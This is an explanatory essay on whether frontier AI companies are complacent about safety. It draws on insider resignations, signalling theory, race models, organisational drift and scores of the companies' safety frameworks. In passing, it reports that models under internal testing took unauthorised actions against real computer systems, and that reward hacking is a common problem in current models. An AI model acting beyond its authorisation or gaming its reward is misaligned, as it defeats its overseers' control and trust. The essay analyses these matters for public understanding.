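# Are AI Developers Complacent About Safety? The Evidence and What Would Show a Change

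## What the claim of complacency says and who disputes it

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. For more than a decade, researchers have warned that very capable AI could do enormous harm if people misuse it or fail to control it. Critics say frontier developers paid little attention to these warnings until recently and are still complacent, meaning that they take too little care given the risks they know of or openly admit. The companies deny this, and some outside observers dispute at least part of it.

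The argument reached a very large public after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, but he criticised them differently. Calcalist quoted him as saying that "At OpenAI, many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understand the stakes and are "locked in a race to get there first". Some reports left out "many", which made his remark about part of OpenAI's staff seem to apply to all of them.

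OpenAI's chief scientist had used almost the same language two days earlier, writing in *An Alien Mind* that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes" (Pachocki, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). Given this much agreement about the danger, the open dispute is about how AI developers are acting.

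Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views within days, but that is little evidence of whether he is right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, some by much more senior people, and noted that repetition can spread a claim widely whether it is true or false.

### Three explanations for the same conduct

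Suppose a company releases a model after a hurried safety test. An outsider who sees only the release can explain it in at least three ways, and each leads to different expectations about what else the company does.

One explanation is unconcern, meaning that the people in charge do not believe the risk is serious. If so, one would expect them to skip precautions even when these take little effort and no rival is close, to sound calmer in private than in public, and to start issuing warnings only when they have something to gain. In his remark about OpenAI, Coxon accused "many" of the staff of unconcern, but not specifically the leadership. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers may sound measured in public and express greater fear in private, which is the opposite of what one would expect from unconcerned leaders. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, likewise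 wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

Under-investment is a different failing, in which leaders accept that the risk is serious but still give it too little staff, money, computing power or authority. One would expect such a company to have a safety team that publishes but loses most of its arguments, and to leave known faults open for months even though repairing them would hardly delay anything. Companies in the same market would also differ a good deal from one another, because managers choose their own budgets.

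Another explanation is competitive pressure, meaning that leaders take the risk seriously but will not slow down while rivals continue. If this is right, developers will be careful when being careful doesn't delay them, and will cut corners when a rival is about to launch. They will also ask governments to bind every developer, and will support such a rule when a legislature drafts one, which is much harder to fake than a general call for regulation. Most of the insiders who spoke up in September favoured this explanation. Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Pachocki similarly said that OpenAI's researchers sought vastly more computing power from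 about 2017 because they thought it was the only way to stay at the frontier and so influence how the technology turned out. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applying the same reasoning to countries: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

These explanations overlap. A race can leave a safety team short of computing power, so competitive pressure may be the cause of under-investment. Someone who never cared much about safety can also use the race as an excuse, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. Coxon himself spoke of what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helps people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead. The three explanations still matter separately because they call for different remedies. Better evidence might move an unconcerned executive.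 A willing board can correct under-investment on its own within a quarter. If competitive pressure is the main cause, though, evidence or goodwill inside one company will do little, and only an agreement or law that also binds its rivals would change conduct.

### The record from 2013 to 2024

The claim of complacency combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that developers gave safety little thought before some date. The second is that they do too little about it now, given what they now know. A company could have warned of the risks early and still be complacent today, or have come to the subject late and now be careful.

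The written record of AI leaders' concern about safety starts earlier than many critics assume. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 62-page transcript from October 2013 in which Amodei, who did not then work in the technology industry, debated how to guard against dangerous superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the problem. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's three founders signed it, as did Musk, who gave $10 million for research grants. That year Sam Altman, soon to be a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a line cited in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*.

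"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" followed in June 2016. Amodei, by then at Google, wrote it with colleagues there and at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They wanted to turn a general worry into problems that machine-learning researchers could work on with existing systems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task its designers had in mind. Another was oversight, or how to train a system properly when it is too expensive for a person to check everything it does. Both problems are still open, and reward hacking is now a common complaint about current models.

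Alexander gave some evidence of how much effort stood behind the words. He quoted a podcast from July 2017 in which Amodei, who had moved to OpenAI, described its safety team as "myself and Paul Christiano", with a third person due in a few weeks. He also retold a story from the *New Yorker* about Page Hedley, a lawyer whom Amodei hired that year as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed to OpenAI's executives that they prevent an arms race by building a coalition of AI laboratories. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one participant's memory of a meeting, years later, but it fits Alexander's wider account of the period, in which Amodei's faction pressed for safety and Brockman's for business, and Brockman usually won.

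For several years after that, the industry's leaders made few joint statements. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence declaration from the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign, and he has long dismissed the fear. Two months later seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to protect unreleased models against theft, and to report publicly on what their models could do. Outsiders have since scored how well the companies kept these promises. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Meta and xAI went further. They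 promised to say in advance what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. A pause commitment is a promise of this sort, to stop training or withhold a model whose risks the company cannot adequately control.

The claim of past inattention is wrong if it means that nobody in charge had thought about the danger. By 2015 or soon after, the people who went on to lead OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written that AI could go catastrophically wrong or that it needed safety research. Amodei and Altman did so before they had an AI company to promote. This is strong evidence that the leaders of those three companies were concerned. Meta is the clearest exception, at least judging by its best-known scientist, though it also signed the later commitments.

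The claim is much stronger if it is about effort. In 2017, a laboratory whose founders thought AI might end humanity had a safety team of two, which looks like under-investment by the founders' own standards, even allowing for how small and weak AI was then. The companies also made no joint promise specific enough for an outsider to check until the summer of 2023. Signatures are also poor predictors of behaviour. Musk signed a call in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and announced xAI that July. Amodei defends not pausing then on the grounds that there was little to do with the time. In an essay of September 2026, he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. That is a reasonable argument about pausing, but it does not explain the size of the safety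 teams.

### The documents and laws in dispute

Present complacency is harder to judge, partly because much of the evidence comes from documents that the companies write themselves. One such document is a safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. A company might say that it will test whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon and, if it can, hold the model back until certain safeguards are in place. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a government-commissioned review of the evidence, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They added that most of what companies do to manage these risks remains voluntary.

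A system card is the document a company publishes with a particular model, reporting its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The framework sets out what the company will do in general, and readers can check the system card for signs that it did so. Internal deployment means a company's own use of a model, often before its public release, for tasks such as writing code or running experiments. If the system card appears only on release day, the company may have relied on the model for weeks or months while outsiders knew nothing about it. That delay mattered less when models could only answer questions. In the summer of 2026, as Nolan noted, models under internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions against real computer systems.

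Laws now back some of these voluntary practices. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state, and bars them from punishing employees who raise safety concerns. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU's AI Act.

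### Who holds which position

Critics who see recklessness differ over whom they accuse. Coxon blamed both of his former employers. Reid Hoffman, an investor and former OpenAI board member, was more selective. In October 2025 he praised several developers and wrote that some others "are making decisions that clearly disregard safety and societal impact", according to Fortune (2025). He named nobody in that passage, but his example, bots that "sometimes go full-fascist", fits xAI's Grok, which had praised Hitler that summer. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation that prompted it.

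Other critics distrust both the companies and the whistleblower. Shultz (2026) argued in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* that the industry is not serious about slowing down, but he also found Coxon's interviews thin and wanted harder evidence of what Coxon had seen in only a few months at Anthropic. His complaint seems fair, because Coxon's testimony is good evidence of what people in the laboratories believe but much weaker evidence that any particular safeguard failed.

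Company leaders reply that they have put caution first all along. "We have tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit," Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), though he added that more prudence was now needed. Altman told Fortune in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that "we will not put the world in harm's way" to get the benefits of AI. Some of the companies' statements that month fit this claim less well. Huamani reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) that Anthropic had recently announced it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", which leaves open whether it had done so before. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, reported that Altman expected a downside from "this shift of focus to safety".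 The phrase implies that the focus used to be elsewhere, but it is the reporter's summary, and Altman may have put it differently.

Altman's position also depends on which risks he means. Stanciuc reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026) that he told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable. Less than two weeks later, according to Revell's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (2026), he argued that the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits far outweigh them. The two statements are consistent if hacks and catastrophes are separate, but Pachocki doubts they will stay that way. He expects the boundary between misuse and AI systems acting on their own to blur as the systems become more independent.

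Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with a long-standing interest in AI risk, defends the companies on a narrower point, arguing that their warnings are sincere. He gives three reasons. First, experts outside the companies are as worried as those inside; in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. Second, the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Third, the warnings would make a stupid corporate plot. The second reason is the most persuasive, because warnings given in 2013 could not have been meant to protect the share price of a company that did not yet exist. But sincerity only rules out unconcern. A sincere leader can still under-fund the safety team or refuse to slow down, and Alexander's own history of OpenAI includes many examples of both.

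The view that the warnings are hype, or a bid for favourable regulation, has supporters in Washington. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the calls to slow down. He mainly accuses the leading companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules which they can meet and smaller competitors cannot. According to Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. The companies do have this incentive, but that does not make their warnings insincere, still less untrue. The investor Gavin Baker, who opposes the rules that Amodei wants, said that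 Amodei was surely sincere and that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. Markets around the world dipped after four leading developers endorsed a possible pause, which also counts somewhat against the hype theory.

This camp differs from the critics in more than harshness, because if the danger is invented, a company that takes few precautions against it is not complacent. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the risk is, and experts disagree widely on that. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that many serious researchers put the chance of extinction far below Hubinger's figure, some of them at effectively zero. An outsider can test the companies for complacency without settling this, by comparing their conduct with the risk they themselves admit to. When a company's head of alignment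 science gives a figure above 10%, and adds that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, he sets a very demanding standard for his own employer.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction means "deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", such as military systems that already use AI to kill people. The same story listed mass surveillance and the environmental impact of data centres among the topics that the companies would find less comfortable. Her objection holds even if the extreme risks are real, because a developer could be attentive to superintelligence and complacent about a weapons contract it signed last year. We can therefore infer very little about its care over one from evidence of its care over the other.

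## How outsiders can tell changed priorities from changed statements

A company will probably say it takes safety more seriously whether it has changed its priorities or only wants people to think so. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, at first in job markets, and political scientists have studied it in relations between hostile states. They usually advise looking for actions that require a sacrifice someone insincere wouldn't make.

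### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) describes an employer who cannot tell how productive applicants are before hiring them. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, counting time and effort as well as money, and it has no effect on productivity. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers who reached that level would end up with 2 − y*, so they will not do so if y* is above 1. More productive workers would end up with 2 − y*/2, which is more than 1 as long as y* is below 2. If y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get that much education, so the employer can use it to infer a worker's productivity.

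An action is evidence that an AI company's leaders care about safety only if careless leaders would lose more by taking it than careful ones would. Spence pointed out that if education were equally burdensome for more and less productive workers, they would all choose the same amount and the employer would learn nothing. Expense alone is therefore not enough to make an action informative. A six-week launch delay, for example, loses revenue for both careless and careful leaders, but leaders who think the model may be dangerous gain time to fix it. If the company was short of computing power that month and could not have launched anyway, careless leaders would have lost almost nothing by delaying, so the delay would be poor evidence of care.

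Frontier AI developers have a reason to keep their promises that Spence's workers lack. His workers enter the market so rarely that they have no reputation to protect, whereas AI companies make new claims every few months to the same customers and officials, who can punish a broken promise later. But Spence's employer learns some time after hiring whether a worker is any good. Outsiders seldom get such feedback about a company's priorities, because a company can be careless for years without a visible accident.

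In October 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the idea to AI in "Decoding Intentions", a report by Andrew Imbrie and others. The report defined costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender fails to follow through. This is broader than Spence's idea because a statement alone can qualify.

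CSET described four kinds of signal, which differ in when the sender incurs the cost. Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models, which costs little unless the sender breaks it. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, as when a company builds expensive testing facilities. Installment costs are incurred later, and CSET's examples include continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can recover them over time, as with research into more interpretable models, which may also lead to better products. A pause commitment ties a company's hands, so its value as a signal depends on how much the company would suffer by breaking it.

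OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a long system card. Researchers thought well of the document, but CSET judged that it did less to convince a wider audience because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. That launch had alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through its internal reviews faster. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a modest research preview, not as a message about safety. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* therefore warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments.

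The other decision was Anthropic's choice to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. CSET treated the lost revenue as an installment cost that made the company's commitment to safety more credible. Amodei later said that the delay lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but a lead in the consumer market would probably have had some value.

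Helen Toner, who co-wrote the CSET report, sat on OpenAI's board. She has said that the comparison enraged Altman and that he lied to other directors to get her removed (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Her account suggests that Altman cared a good deal about how outsiders read these signals.

### How far a signal should move an outsider

A small calculation shows why a statement and a costly action deserve such different weight. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a company's priorities have changed. The company then issues a strong statement about safety. The outsider thinks such a statement is 90% likely if priorities have changed and 70% likely if they haven't, since almost every company issues them. To update, one multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

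1 × (0.90 / 0.70) ≈ 1.29, which is a probability of about 56%.

Next the company delays a profitable product to fix a safety problem. The outsider thinks this is 30% likely if priorities have changed and only 5% likely if they haven't:

1.29 × (0.30 / 0.05) ≈ 7.7, which is a probability of about 89%.

The delay is much stronger evidence than the statement, even though it was unlikely whether or not the company's priorities had changed. A sincere company may never delay anything, perhaps because its tests turn up nothing worrying, so the absence of a delay is weak evidence of bad faith. If the company had issued its statement and then not delayed, the same arithmetic would have put the outsider's estimate at about 49%, almost exactly where it began.

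The calculation assumes that, once we know whether priorities have changed, the statement makes the delay no more or less likely. This may well be false for two signals from one company. Its executives may have planned both as a single campaign ahead of a share sale or a vote on a law, in which case a company with unchanged priorities that issues the statement is also more likely to delay something. If that raises the chance of a delay from such a company from 5% to 15%, the delay only doubles the odds that priorities have changed, and the outsider ends up 72% confident that they have. A third signal from the same campaign would add still less. Outsiders can easily overcount the evidence from a company that publishes a lot, because ten announcements may all result from one decision.

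### Why worried teams may still cut corners

Even if outsiders become convinced that a company's leaders are sincere, the company still faces competitive pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from the University of Oxford, shows how strong that pressure can be. It models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

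Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random from a range whose maximum is µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when µ is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

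In the simplest version no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it. But there is also a 1 in n chance, with n teams, that it would have won anyway, and in that case it has only added to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the loss are equal, so that se/µ = 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en), and the probability of disaster is

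1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en.

With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | No one knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
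|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer in every column. More teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams.

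The paper reports the surprising result that knowledge of teams' capabilities always increases the danger compared with complete ignorance, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows a rival is close behind, has a definite reason to cut safety. This result is about knowledge of capabilities, so it does not imply that companies should hide their precautions.

Every team in this model counts a disaster as the worst outcome and knows exactly how its own choices affect the likelihood of one. The teams still cause a disaster at least half the time when enmity between them is at its highest. These percentages are not forecasts, because the modeled race happens only once and has a definite finish line, and the teams cannot talk or sign agreements and have no regulator. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) noted that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally.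 A smaller accident that mainly hurt the team responsible would give it more reason to be careful.

More recent models let companies adjust as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms that can pause, race or do something in between at every moment while safety research advances. In one equilibrium, equally advanced firms both pause while their capabilities are only slightly beyond what safety research can handle, but race once they are far beyond it. Permanent racing can also be an equilibrium, even when safety research is very fast. Pausing is easier to sustain when the danger is greater and the firms are more patient. Hidden capabilities can make it harder, according to the summary of related work in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This is compatible with the 2013 result because knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to cut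 corners in a single race, whereas firms that have agreed to hold back need to see that the other is doing so.

### When companies can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that a race could reduce safety but would not necessarily do so. Drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. The three thought the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. These forces are weaker in AI, partly because buyers can't judge how safe a model is and partly because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

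If companies would themselves prefer a safer industry, then they have a collective action problem, in which each would gain if all were careful but none wants to be careful alone. Askell and colleagues wrote this as a game with four payoffs for each company. Call them a if both companies are careful, b if it is careful and its rival isn't, c if it cuts corners while its rival is careful, and d if both cut corners. If p is its estimate of the chance that the rival will be careful, then being careful makes sense when

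pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

The inequality implies that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other (high p), if they gain a lot from being careful together (high a), if being careful alone does not ruin them (high b), if they gain little by exploiting a careful rival (low c), and if a race in which everyone cuts corners would be very bad for all of them (low d). With made-up payoffs of a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, a company should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to be careful too. A fine that takes 1 away from anyone who cuts corners lowers that threshold to one-third. A modest penalty can therefore persuade some companies to be careful, even if it would never deter one that is certain its rival will cut corners.

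Askell and colleagues were also hopeful because companies compete over many rounds, which lets them build trust early and retaliate against cheats, and because being first is sometimes no great advantage. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". But Askell and colleagues admitted that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement. This is a serious difficulty because trust is the only factor in the inequality that a company cannot supply by itself.

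*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a contest. Paired volunteers chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. People were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, so both predictions registered in advance failed. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind seemed to have the same effect, but that result was less certain because it was not significant in one of the two fullest statistical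 models. Volunteers playing for small stakes are also in a very different position from executives deciding whether to release a model. Still, the experiment gives some support to the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness even when they are not especially inclined to take risks.

### Drift and decoupling inside organisations

In these models, poor safety is a company's choice. Askell and colleagues noted that a real company might invest too little in safety without foreseeing the consequences, and sociologists have studied how this happens.

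The best-known account is Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) retells the story and applies it to AI companies. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but managers took each safe return as further proof that the erosion was acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold might make the seals fail. NASA, which would once have required proof that a launch was safe, by then expected the engineers to prove that this one was unsafe.

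Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster until breaking it becomes normal. Specialisation makes it worse because each department sees its own small departures from the rules and few people see the total, which Vaughan called structural secrecy. This can happen without anyone being wicked or even insincere, and the managers who approved the launch believed it was safe.

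Barkett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI companies, where each release without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next. The mechanism is plausible, but they chose *Challenger* and two other famous disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. Many other organisations may have drifted and avoided disaster, either through luck or because they noticed and corrected themselves.

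In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly to look legitimate. Nils Brunsson later developed a similar idea about the difference between what organisations say and what they do. The result is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its actions. For example, a company might set up a safety board to satisfy investors and then never let it block a product. In 2026 *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing*, a study of Chinese companies, applied decoupling to firms that exaggerate their use of AI, and attributed the practice partly to how little outsiders can verify.

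Decoupling is not always permanent. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), which applies the theory to technology companies, stresses that employees can turn a policy adopted for show into actual practice. If a company writes a safety framework to please a government, a worried engineer can still quote it at a meeting.

If standards are drifting, one would expect sincere staff, completed paperwork and a slow change in what counts as an acceptable result, with no particular effort to hide the bad parts. If policies are decoupled from practice, the documents should look better than the conduct, and the gap should be widest where outsiders can see least. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applies this distinction to companies that revise their safety frameworks. Structural secrecy would leave some changes, good or bad, out of the public account because the people writing it did not know about them. Decoupling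 would make unfavourable changes less visible than favourable ones, and Zhu's count of revisions fits that prediction better. A company can have both problems, however. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) found permanent rush and merely symbolic compliance among the recurring hazards in earlier technological disasters.

### Five tests for an indicator

These arguments lead to five tests for any possible sign of changed priorities, such as a policy, a headcount or a postponed launch.

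The most basic test is whether the company gives something up. Following Spence, outsiders should consider how much an insincere company would lose by doing the same thing. A careless company worth hundreds of billions might easily donate $10 million to safety research for the publicity, because the sum is trivial to it. A company loses nothing on the day it makes a promise, so outsiders should ask what would happen to it if it broke the promise. A delay such as Anthropic's postponement of a training run in late 2026 is better evidence of changed priorities, provided the company could really have gone ahead.

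Outsiders must also be able to check what a company says it has done. Where they can't, the company's statements can most easily differ from its conduct, and it can easily claim a sacrifice it hasn't made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information, so that the public need not rely on companies "grading their own homework". In the meantime, a dated release or a signed contract is better evidence than a company's description of its own culture.

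Outsiders also need a baseline, since a single measurement cannot show a change. If a company says that 100 people work on safety, we need to know how many did so two years ago and how fast the rest of the staff grew. A standard that the company wrote down before it had a product to launch is a better baseline than its most recent practice. The *Challenger* managers compared each flight with the previous one, which is how the standard slipped so far without anyone noticing.

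A company might take a safety measure because of law or commercial interest, even if its priorities have not changed. In the illustrative calculation, the safety statement moved the odds so little because a company that had not changed was still 70% likely to make it. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to have safety frameworks, so having one is very weak evidence of a developer's priorities. Better protection against model theft is also ambiguous, because a stolen model is a commercial loss as well as a danger. Such measures may make people much safer, but they are weak evidence of what the company would do if they were neither required nor profitable.

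The hardest test is whether a precaution lasts when a rival moves ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and the same team with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1, even though its values haven't changed. Good behaviour by a company that is comfortably ahead is therefore weak evidence of what it will do in a close race.

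Signals can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and identifies two problems that also apply to companies. The gain from breaking a promise may grow until it far exceeds any penalty that seemed large when the promise was made, so an insincere party can behave well and wait. Leaders may also change their minds or be replaced, and then even a signal that was honest when it was sent no longer reflects the intentions of those in charge.

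How a company behaves when it gains or loses the lead also helps to distinguish the three explanations for poor safety practice. If it drops a precaution that it had kept at some expense soon after a rival's launch, competitive pressure is the most likely cause. If it never took the precaution, even when it was well ahead, unconcern or under-investment is a better explanation.

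## What companies' safety frameworks promise and how revisions changed them

A safety framework is mostly a list of conditional promises. The promises' value as evidence depends on how precise they are and on what the company does when keeping them is about to become expensive.

### From a test result to a required response

Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons is a good example of such a promise because the company has had to act on it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines the threshold as AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

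Under the version of its safety framework in force in 2025, Anthropic promised a full assessment whenever a new model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last one (a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms), or after six months of later improvements. Staff wrote up the results for the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who made the final decision and shared it with the board.

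Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the latest rewrite of its policy that its models now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low. Passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high, either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

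In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. These include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for anything that might help with a weapon. They also include stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic had promised that if it could not protect the weights well enough, it would pause training of any model at least as capable until it could.

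Anthropic says that the need to comply pushed it to build better classifiers, which is plausible and counts in the framework's favour. But much depended on how the company itself interpreted the word "significantly". The company could also change the response. According to its log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), it amended a footnote in the same month so that the security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. Previously, the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state.

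### What twelve frameworks commit their companies to

The most detailed assessment of these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scored the twelve companies that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Six others had promised a framework but had not published one.

The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Firm promises ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the first scoring and two more reviewed it.

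No company scored well. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is what a company would score if it copied the best existing promise on each criterion.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
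| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Peer ceiling | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

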